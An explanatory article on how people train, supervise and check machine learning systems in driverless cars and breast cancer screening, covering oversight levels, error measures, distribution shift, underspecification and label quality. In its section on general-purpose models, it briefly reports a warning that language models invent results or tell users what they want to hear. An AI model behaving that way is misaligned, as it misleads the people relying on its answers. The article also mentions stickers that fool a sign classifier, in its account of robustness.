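# Human supervision and teaching of machine learning in safety-critical tasks

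## What do people do in the training and running of a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A person supplies a large set of cases, usually with the right answer attached, and a training program finds a rule that fits them, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules. Many people call the result AI. It now performs safety-critical tasks, in which an error can injure or kill someone. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has 3,000 driverless taxis, which give over 400,000 rides a week. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

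People still do a lot of work in both tasks, much of it long before the car sets off or the woman has her X-ray, and some of it long afterwards.

### Learning from examples

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of an object. At the start of training the parameters are more or less random, and so are the outputs. The training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output lies from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, many times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

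(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer for that input, n is the number of examples and L is the chosen measure of error.

In older image software, people worked out by hand which features of an image matter. In deep learning, a kind of machine learning, the model finds those features itself. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits deep learning with cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, from 26% to less than 3%.

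The same method applies to driving and breast cancer screening. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 recordings of difficult moments on the road, each 20 seconds long, for researchers training driving models. The model receives video from eight cameras around the car, the car's recent path and speed, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It outputs a path for the next five seconds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tests a Google system that takes the four standard images of a mammogram and outputs a decision on whether to call the woman back, with the suspicious regions marked.

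A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them and still fail on new ones, so engineers test it on cases kept out of training. Xu and colleagues set aside 2,037 recordings for training, 479 for checks during development and 1,505 for the final test, and they withheld the last eight seconds of every test recording. Some cities appear only in the test set, so a model cannot succeed there just by having memorised the streets. Kelly and colleagues likewise replaced any woman in their study whose images the developers had already used to train or test the system.

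### Two senses of supervision

Researchers call this method "supervised learning", where the supervision is the right answer attached to each example. This is a form of teaching, which covers everything people give a system so that it learns, such as labels, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. The word "supervision" causes confusion because lawyers and safety engineers use it to mean human oversight, in which a person approves, monitors, advises or overrides a system while it is in use.

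*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, in which somebody monitors the system and steps in when necessary. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give a named person the job, along with the training and authority to do it, rather than rely on whoever happens to be nearby.

A system can have plenty of one kind of supervision and none of the other. For example, doctors may label every image in a training set, and a hospital may then run the finished software with nobody checking it. Each kind can also inform the other. Gaube and colleagues describe a designer who watches for declining performance across many cases and eventually retrains the system, using the findings of oversight to teach it.

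### Specifying and teaching

People first write the specification, which states what inputs the system will receive and what output counts as correct for each. If nobody can write one, the task is a poor candidate for machine learning. Defining the correct output can be hard. In driving, for example, several paths may be acceptable, so Xu and colleagues did not want to mark a model down merely for departing from the recorded car's path. They had expert raters score three possible paths at a critical moment from 0 to 10, and they grade a model by how closely its path matches the raters' preferences. These ratings are used for grading and are not part of the training set.

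For the screening system, the specification excludes women with breast implants, mammograms with missing or extra views, and images below a certain size. The researchers also had to choose a reference standard, the answer that counts as true when they score a diagnosis. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed with it within 39 months of her screening.

People then teach the model. In the driving recordings, the right answer is the path the car actually took over the next five seconds, so whoever was at the wheel taught by demonstration, perhaps without realizing it. Some of the recordings come from cars that were driving themselves. In screening, teaching means collecting images whose outcome is known. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) point out in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that a mammogram should ideally count as normal only after the woman's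 next screening has confirmed it. The examples are therefore at least a few years old by the time a model learns from them.

### Driving levels and double reading

People's role once the system is in use depends on how much of the task it performs. For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the car handles both, but a human driver must watch constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car is driverless within its operating conditions, such as certain cities or certain weather, and needs nobody to supervise it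 from the driver's seat. Level 5 would extend that to all conditions. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road safety institute, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

A level describes the role that the design gives a person, even if the person doesn't perform it. For example, a driver who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car still has the role of driver.

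Breast screening had a system of human checks well before AI was introduced. In England, the NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024) requires two people to read every mammogram. Blind reading, in which the second reader doesn't know what the first decided, is optional. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, a step known as arbitration. Some clinics also send cases to arbitration when both readers see something abnormal, to avoid unnecessary recalls.

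Kelly and colleagues examined what would happen if AI replaced the second reader. In Lund University's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

### Approving, monitoring, answering and reviewing

In the tightest form of oversight, a person approves each output before it takes effect. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for Level 2 cars, requires this for a "driver-confirmed manoeuvre". The car proposes a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and shows a visual signal, but it must not begin unless the driver confirms. A clinical counterpart in Gaube and colleagues' framework is software that checks a head scan for bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews these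 before deciding on treatment.

Monitoring is a looser form of supervision, in which the system acts on its own and the person steps in if something looks wrong. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a person who approves outputs is usually called "in the loop", and one who monitors with the power to intervene is called "on the loop". A small change of rules can move a driver from approving the car's actions to monitoring them. A post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, describes an amended version of the UN regulation under which the car may start a lane change without confirmation, provided that the driver can reject or override it.

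In a hospital, monitoring can run over weeks rather than seconds. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a safety officer watches for trends in a diagnostic tool's errors, and a clinical lead can suspend use of the tool for the affected conditions. The law requires this general kind of oversight for some systems.

In other arrangements, people help only when a case is referred to them. Waymo's remote assistance staff do not watch its cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and the car's software may use or reject their advice. A car might send a request at a construction site, for example, where an unusual pattern of cones may signal a shifted or closed lane (Waymo, 2024). In a simpler version for breast screening, Kelly and colleagues' workflow sends mammograms to a human second reader if they fall outside the Google system's specification or fail to process. Passing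 a case to a person in this way is called deferral. In this workflow it mostly follows from fixed exclusions, which is different from a system detecting that it is likely to be wrong about a particular image.

Finally, people review what happened. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it uses the reports to track defects and enforce recalls. IIHS notes that companies need not disclose how many miles their cars have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In English breast screening, readers must compare their own results with their colleagues' and take part in reviews of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. These reviews can show whether a reader, or a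 program, keeps missing the same thing.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Judging a diagnostic test, whether a person or a machine performs it, requires at least two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A false positive, or false alarm, is a person without the disease whom the test flags.

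Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. Its specificity is 98.5%, so it wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 149.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

These figures are realistic. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the trial's interim detection rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

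About three in four of the recalled women in the example do not have cancer, even though the test is right about 98.5% of healthy women. This is because of the base rate, the share of people tested who have the disease. Healthy women are so numerous in screening that a small error rate among them produces more recalls than all the cancers do. If 600 of 10,000 women tested had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for women with symptoms, the same test would find 480 of the cancers and raise 141 false alarms, so most of the recalled women would have cancer.

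The low base rate also makes accuracy alone a poor measure. In the first example, a program that labeled every woman healthy would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss every woman who was ill.

A model of this kind typically produces a score, and people choose the threshold above which a score leads to recall. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the system catches more cancers and gives more false alarms. If specificity in the example fell by one percentage point, to 97.5%, about 100 more healthy women would get a worrying letter.

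A sensitivity figure also means little without knowing the reference standard, which determines which cancers are counted. Kelly and colleagues' system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that no reader had spotted at the time.

### Distribution shift

These numbers all measure performance on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it meets in use, can make a system that tested well perform badly. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat the drone easily.

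People may not notice the shift. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a screening AI began to recall about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the X-ray equipment's image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. In their own audit of 498 British mammography machines, Mackenzie and colleagues found seven models, most with several software versions in use at once, so there are many opportunities for this to happen again.

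Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold with data from around 2016, then ran it at 12 London sites from late 2023 without using its output in any woman's care. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases well, but the old threshold was wrong for the new images and patients. Staff noticed the recall rate after about two weeks and reset the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. The second was still more than five points above the human reader's rate, while the team had aimed for a margin of two points.

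Much of the difficulty in driving comes from events that are rare in any set of examples. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and demanding situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then removed the ordinary scenes, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

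## Which tasks can machine learning take on?

Rare events and equipment changes cause more trouble in some tasks than in others, so engineers need to ask early whether a task suits machine learning.

### Task, measure and experience

In the field's standard definition, from Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns when experience E improves its performance at a task T, as measured by P. In breast screening, T is deciding whether to recall a woman, P might be sensitivity at a fixed specificity, and E is a collection of old mammograms with known outcomes. In driving, T is choosing the car's path and E is recorded driving. P is harder to choose, because a car can stay close to the path a human driver took and still crash.

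Driving was an early example of a task that machine learning could take on. *Machine Learning CSE 574* (2004), a set of university lecture slides, describes vehicles that learned to steer by associating image sequences with steering commands and drove at 70 mph for 90 miles on public highways.

Under the definition, a program has learned even if it only improves from terrible to bad. People who want to use a learning program therefore need another way to tell which tasks it could do well.

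### Eight criteria from 2017

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, offered eight criteria for this. They were writing about employment and wanted to predict which parts of people's jobs software would take over. Driving and reading mammograms measure up as follows:

| Criterion | Driving | Reading mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Partly met. Sensor data go in and a path comes out, but several paths may be acceptable. | Met. Four images go in and a recall decision comes out. |
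| Large digital sets of input-output pairs | Met for ordinary driving, but not for rare events. | Met, though outcomes take years to confirm. |
| Clear goals and feedback | Partly met. A crash is clear feedback, but most bad driving ends without one. | Met, after a delay. A biopsy or a later screening settles most cases. |
| No long chains of reasoning or need for common sense | Met most of the time. Roadworks or a police officer's gestures may demand more. | Mostly met, although earlier images and the woman's history can matter. |
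| No need for a detailed explanation | Met on the road, but not after a crash, when investigators want the cause. | Partly met. Marks on the image show where the problem is, but not why it looks like cancer. |
| Tolerance for error | Not met. | Partly met. Other readers and further tests catch some errors. |
| Little change over time | Partly met. Physics stays the same, while roads and vehicles change. | Partly met. Anatomy stays the same, while X-ray equipment and its software change. |
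| No special dexterity or mobility | Met. Motors turn the wheels, and the hard part is deciding where to go. | Met. A radiographer positions the woman, and the software only reads the images. |

Reading mammograms is better suited to machine learning. It requires a single decision about a fixed set of images, nobody has to make that decision within a second, and it usually becomes clear eventually whether the patient had cancer. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought two other parts of a radiologist's job, talking with other doctors and comforting patients, were much less suited to machine learning than reading images.

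Feedback matters because a system that learns only from people's decisions may copy their mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell contrast this with skin cancer, where programs trained with biopsy results as the correct answers diagnosed more accurately than doctors. According to *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice, 2017), one such program learned from more than 130,000 labeled images of skin lesions. Screening programs can also learn from biopsies, but driving has no equivalent test. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, the recording makes a dangerous decision look like a success.

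How much error a task can tolerate depends a lot on what else can correct a mistake, and how quickly. In screening, a second reader or a further test can still correct one. If a car fails to detect a child in the road, other safeguards may have only a second to prevent the crash. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in screening but too high for driving.

Of the criteria Brynjolfsson and Mitchell proposed in 2017, the one about reasoning is now the most outdated. They expected machine learning to do well on tasks that needed only a quick reaction and poorly on those that depended on long chains of logic. General-purpose models can now reason through many steps in mathematics and programming. In a moving car, part of the remaining difficulty is time, because long reasoning is of little use when the car has to brake immediately.

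### Examples in place of a definition

A written specification can require a car to detect pedestrians, but it cannot list every camera image that contains one. An engineer might define a pedestrian as a person on foot on or near the road, but programming this by hand would mean turning "person" into a rule about the colors of pixels. The rule would have to cover a child half hidden by a parked van but ignore the figure on a bus-stop poster. It would also have to cover people in wheelchairs, whom the engineer's definition leaves out. Waymo (2026) simulates a scene for its cars in which a pedestrian is dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

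A tumor is malignant if its tissue can invade its surroundings and spread. A mammogram records how much of the X-ray beam the breast absorbed, and nobody has found a rule about brightness and shape that separates every cancer from every harmless lump. The label comes from another test, usually a biopsy, and training has to find whatever patterns in the image help predict it.

People are good at recognizing things they cannot define. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". For decades, this inability to explain what we know limited what programmers could automate. Machine learning avoids the limit by using examples instead of a definition. According to the National Academies, a traditional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its training examples. A wrong label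 is therefore an error in the specification, and the specification is incomplete if the examples leave out a kind of pedestrian.

Categories that seem obvious can also fail in unusual cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

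Safety engineers usually check a component against its written specification, clause by clause. With a learned component, they must instead judge whether the training examples cover enough situations. The National Academies want them to state in advance how much data a component needs and in what ways the data must vary. For a car, it would probably have to vary in weather and lighting.

### Equally good models that behave differently

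Even a very large set of examples leaves some questions open, just as the equation x + y = 10 does not determine x − y. The pairs (3, 7) and (9, 1) both satisfy the equation, but x − y is −4 for the first and 8 for the second.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with almost the same low average error on new cases of the same kind as the training examples. The usual test on held-out cases measures only this error, so engineers cannot use it to tell the models apart. Yet the models may behave differently on other kinds of cases, and which one the engineers get can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from.

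A better-known fault arises when a model can do well on the training data by relying on the wrong clue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink markings that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Training on such images encourages every model to use the ink, so all of them should fail in the same way, whereas underspecified models can fail in different ways even when trained on identical data.

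To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models had the same design, data and starting point from earlier training on ordinary photographs, and differed only in the random starting values for the final stage. Their accuracy was similar on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the probabilities that two of the models gave with how often patients had the disease. The comparison gave very similar results for both models on the familiar cameras, but markedly different results on the new one.

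The effect was larger in a test on everyday objects. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions, where the spread between models looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type. D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

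A hospital cannot infer from a good test score how a model will behave with its own cameras. Retraining is also risky, because the new version may match the old one's score and still behave differently on unusual cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which test a model under conditions chosen for their practical importance, such as an unfamiliar camera or a particular group of patients.

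### How much data a task needs

More examples usually reduce errors, and the rate at which they do so is fairly predictable. Error tends to follow a learning curve of the form

error ≈ a · n⁻ᵇ + c

where n is the number of examples, a is a constant, b sets how steeply the error falls, and c is a floor that more data will not lower. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the curves for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. Theory had mostly predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, but they found values between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

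If we ignore the floor, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. With an illustrative b of 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as much. With a b of 0.07, halving it would take about 20,000 times as much.

Driving models also follow curves of this kind. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of recorded human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. As they increased computing power, using larger models and more data together, the prediction error fell as a power of the computing used. The error also seemed to be approaching a floor, but they could not tell whether this came from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits of their data.

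*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much driving data a model needs to improve. The researchers trained an NVIDIA model, which takes camera images and outputs the car's path for the next three seconds, on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.4, towards a high floor. From the largest set, they estimated that a further 1% cut in error would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% cut 29,000 and a 5% cut 273,000. These are extrapolations from a formula that had already tended to underestimate how much data the model needed. The model needed so much data partly because it was small, and a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

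A third study, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports a similar flattening for another NVIDIA driving model. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced the average error in the predicted path from 1.016 to 0.880 meters. Quadrupling the data to 2 million segments reduced the error only to 0.874 meters. However, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so the largest set may not have had its full effect.

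All these errors measure how far a predicted path lies from a recorded one, not how well the model drives. When Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA let their models steer in a simulator, the distance driven before leaving the road reached about one kilometer with 256 hours of training data and did not improve with more. The researchers attribute this partly to small steering errors, which carry the car into positions the human drivers never got into, so the recordings don't show how to recover. In Waymo's simulations, by contrast, failures kept falling as the models grew. The two studies differ too much to isolate the reason. For example, Waymo's models received the positions of other road users and the recent history of the scene, while NVIDIA's worked from the current camera images.

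### Rare events

An average over all driving also hides how little of the data concerns danger. In Naumann and colleagues' recordings, 91.8% of the driving is lane keeping. Suppose a hazard occurs once per million miles. Collecting 1,000 examples of it would take a billion miles. The 5.6 million miles in Baniodeh and colleagues' data would contain five or six. Waymo's cars, which had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, would have encountered it about 200 times.

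Cancer screening has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If 60 in 10,000 women screened have cancer, collecting 1,000 examples of cancer takes about 170,000 screenings. Collecting 1,000 examples of a type that makes up 1% of cancers takes about 17 million.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how additional training data affects driving models in dangerous moments. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values to see whether those values contained a prediction of where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later. With more training data, the models got better at disregarding irrelevant vehicles, but in simulated near-collisions the correct prediction about the dangerous car often appeared too late. When the researchers replaced a wrong internal prediction with the right one, the planned path tended to become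 safer, which suggests that the late predictions contributed to the danger. These were research models trained on scenes without traffic lights, so the result may not apply to commercial cars.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes real recordings of safety-critical events as costly and dependent on chance, and reports growing use of "world models", which generate artificial scenes, to make up for the shortage. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a tornado or an elephant in words, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different path, and the model produces matching camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings. Waymo says its software has driven billions of virtual miles, but its announcement gives no figures for how much this reduces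 errors on real roads. An artificial elephant may also move in ways that a real one doesn't, and the car's software could learn those false movements.

Genie 3 is also an example of pretraining, in which a model learns first from plentiful general data and then from scarcer data on the task itself. Pretraining can also make better use of driving recordings, because predicting the next images gives a model far more to learn from than the few numbers in a recorded path. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that adding image prediction increases the benefit of more driving data. However, pretraining does not remove underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues' ten retinal models diverged despite having the same pretraining.

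### What general-purpose models have changed

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell assumed that each task would need its own large set of input-output pairs. Foundation models, very large models trained on broad collections of data, have weakened that requirement. The National Academies explain that these models learn mostly by predicting one part of a text or image from the rest. The right answers are already in the text or image, so nobody has to label the data. After this training, a user can often just describe a new task in words.

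General models can interpret driving scenes to some extent without specialized training. *Alpamayo-R1* reports scores for several models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, without training on that set. GPT-4V, a general model from 2023, scored 59.6%, and NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason scored highest at 66.2%. Current general models are more capable, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. Steering through a scene requires much more than answering questions about it, and *Alpamayo-R1* used up to 2 million segments of driving video to train a model to steer. Waymo likewise had to give Genie 3 specialized training before it could produce lidar readings.

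People still need to check a model's output. Scoring GPT-4V at 59.6% required a set of questions and a way to judge the answers. Even if a model can learn a task from few examples, people need many to measure how often it is wrong, and test cases for rare hazards are as scarce as the training cases were. Checking may matter more than before, since a general model will produce an answer to almost anything. The National Academies warn that language models can invent results or tell users what they seem to want to hear, and that the models' size has made it virtually impossible to trace an output back to its causes.

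### What machine learning lacks for safety-critical use

The National Academies report, which describes the field as of the end of 2024, compares a 3% error rate on ImageNet, from the best image classifier it cites, with a common target for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet errors are measured per image and engineers often count failures per hour of operation. But more data will clearly not close the gap. Even if error kept falling with an exponent b of 0.3 and had no minimum, going from 3% to one in a billion would take about 10²⁵ times as many examples.

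The committee concludes that engineers must build safe systems out of parts that are not safe enough on their own, for instance by adding radar and lidar for moments when the cameras fail. It also lists four qualities that learned components need and mostly lack:

- **Uncertainty for each case.** The component should report how likely it is to be wrong about this particular input, so that a car can slow down and gather more data.
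- **Traceability.** After an error, engineers should be able to find the training data responsible, or establish that the system was outside its operating conditions.
- **Knowledge of its own limits.** A diagnostic system should detect that an X-ray shows a disease absent from its training.
- **Robustness.** Small disturbances should not change the answer. The National Academies describe an experiment in which a few stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

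Detecting unfamiliar cases is especially difficult because the methods assume that the training data already vary in every important way that new cases might. The committee acknowledges that nobody can check this before the system is in use. It therefore wants a permanent process, partly automated and partly human, for finding new kinds of cases, collecting data on them and retraining the system.

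New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, goes further and argues that the difficulty or impossibility of using machine learning in safety-critical applications will keep its economic effects "sharply limited". Thousands of driverless taxis and the Swedish screening programs already use it in such applications, so it is hard to call such use impossible. The argument is stronger as a claim about guarantees, because none of the methods above can guarantee a given error rate in conditions that the data do not cover.

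The disagreement comes partly from what each profession tries to optimize. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Committee chair George Pappas adds that safety engineers restrict where a system operates until it is safe enough, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. Driverless taxis and the Google screening system follow the safety engineers' approach by operating only within set limits.

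## How do people teach a machine a task where errors injure?

How well a system does its task depends largely on how people teach it, and keeping it within set limits does not make it good at the task. People mainly teach a system by labeling cases, demonstrating the task, correcting the system while it works, or rating what it produces.

### Labels and the experts who supply them

When a doctor labels a mammogram as cancer, the training program treats the label as true and adjusts the model to reproduce it. Two reviews of medical imaging, cited in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), note that a large model can learn to reproduce wrong labels as well as right ones, and that this affects rare categories most. If 50 of 10,000 training images show a certain disease and 20 of the 50 are labeled "healthy", the model loses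 40% of its examples of that disease. In the paper's own data, each patient's two eyes shared one set of diagnoses, although the doctors' notes recorded which eye had which disease, so the researchers took new labels from the notes.

Some labels are wrong because nobody examined the image to assign them. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) studied public collections of chest X-rays in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the largest collections hold about 600,000 images between them, and their builders used software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. One radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labeled the image as pneumonia. For the study, two radiologists checked a sample of the labels and often disagreed with them.

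Having experts label every image would avoid that mistake, but experts disagree too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that five radiologists independently labeled 500 chest X-rays. All five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 32 images and ruled it out in 200, but they disagreed on more than half of the images.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes this kind of disagreement, which often reflects real uncertainty about the case, from label noise, where a label is wrong. Rechecking the labels can correct a misclick, but if the image doesn't contain the answer, doctors need a different test to settle the case.

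### Opinion and biopsy

The choice of reference standard can matter more than how carefully people apply it. In *Node-RADS in cervical cancer*, senior and junior doctors read scans of 439 patients to judge whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The senior readers initially disagreed about only six patients. Judged against tissue examined under a microscope, however, they found 76.4% of the patients whose nodes contained cancer, and the junior readers found 54.6%. Specificity was about 97% for both groups. A model that learned perfectly from the senior readers' labels would therefore miss about a quarter of the patients with cancer in their nodes, and checking how often the readers agreed would not reveal this.

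A test against expert opinion also cannot show that a model is better than the experts, because when the model is right about a patient and the experts are wrong, the test counts this as the model's error. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of growths on the surface of the eye, treats agreement with tissue results and agreement with specialists as separate outcomes. Its three specialists gave their opinions without knowing the tissue results.

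A biopsy still needs someone to interpret it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently examined tissue from 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. The panel's final diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases, so a model trained on the local diagnoses would have learned from many labels that the panel rejected.

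The local rate of disagreement was only 5.7% at one hospital, where two pathologists must agree before diagnosing melanoma. That hospital also uses additional tissue stains and special microscopy, so the second pathologist may not be the only reason for the low rate.

### Combining several opinions

The most common way to combine labels is a majority vote. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, at least five of the eight pathologists agreed on 90.9% of the lesions. The most experienced pathologist decided the other 72 and labeled 37 of them "invasive melanoma". This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and non-invasive melanoma less often. The tie-break therefore gave one expert's habits a lot of influence over the cases on which experts differ.

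*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects that a majority vote hides which cases were borderline. It discusses soft labels as an alternative. If six of eight pathologists diagnose melanoma, the label becomes 0.75 instead of 1, and training pushes the model's score towards that value. The hospital must still choose a threshold for treatment, but doctors can see from the score that the case is difficult.

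Annotators also differ in skill. Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimate both how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each case is. An answer from someone who usually gets difficult cases right then counts for more. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image collections, uses such a model to produce its labels. In a test on 400 images labeled by three experts, leaving out one expert at a time produced labels that closely matched the originals, with a kappa of 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But these methods usually infer reliability from agreement, so if most annotators share a mistaken belief, the one who is right looks unreliable.

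### Wrong labels in the test

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured error rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 images with two possible answers, and 50 of the labels are wrong at random. A model gives the true answer for 980 images, so it is 98% accurate. About 49 of those 980 correct answers fall on images with wrong labels, and the test marks them as errors. Of the 20 wrong answers, about one happens to match a wrong label and counts as correct. The model scores 931 + 1 = 932, or 93.2%. In general, if a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels,

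measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The measured error rate in the example is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. A perfect model would score only 95%, and a model could reach 100% only by being wrong on 50 images.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models, which makes sense if the errors are mostly random, because random errors lower every good model's score. In a safety-critical task, however, people need to know the actual error rate as well as the ranking. Systematic label errors can also change the ranking, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

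The distortion is far worse when a disease is rare. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, 497 healthy women are labeled "cancer", along with 57 of the 60 who are ill. A perfect model would flag only 57 of these 554 women, so its sensitivity would appear to be 10%. Developers of screening systems therefore have good reason to wait years for confirmed outcomes.

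### Letting the model choose what to label

Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to use it on the most useful cases. In active learning, people label a small random set of cases and train a first model on it. The model then scores a large unlabeled set, and a program selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, or where several models' predictions differ. Experts label those cases, engineers retrain the model, and the process repeats. If the model already classifies 90,000 of 100,000 mammograms as normal with high confidence, labeling more like those would probably improve it little.

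Experts can find wrong labels more efficiently by checking the images on which a model disagrees with the existing label. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), experts reviewed 1,789 such images of white blood cells. The label was wrong in 54.5% of cases, the model was wrong in 34.9%, and the rest were ambiguous. The experts also reviewed 1,954 images on which the model and label agreed, and found that 8% of those labels were wrong, about one-seventh the rate among the disagreements.

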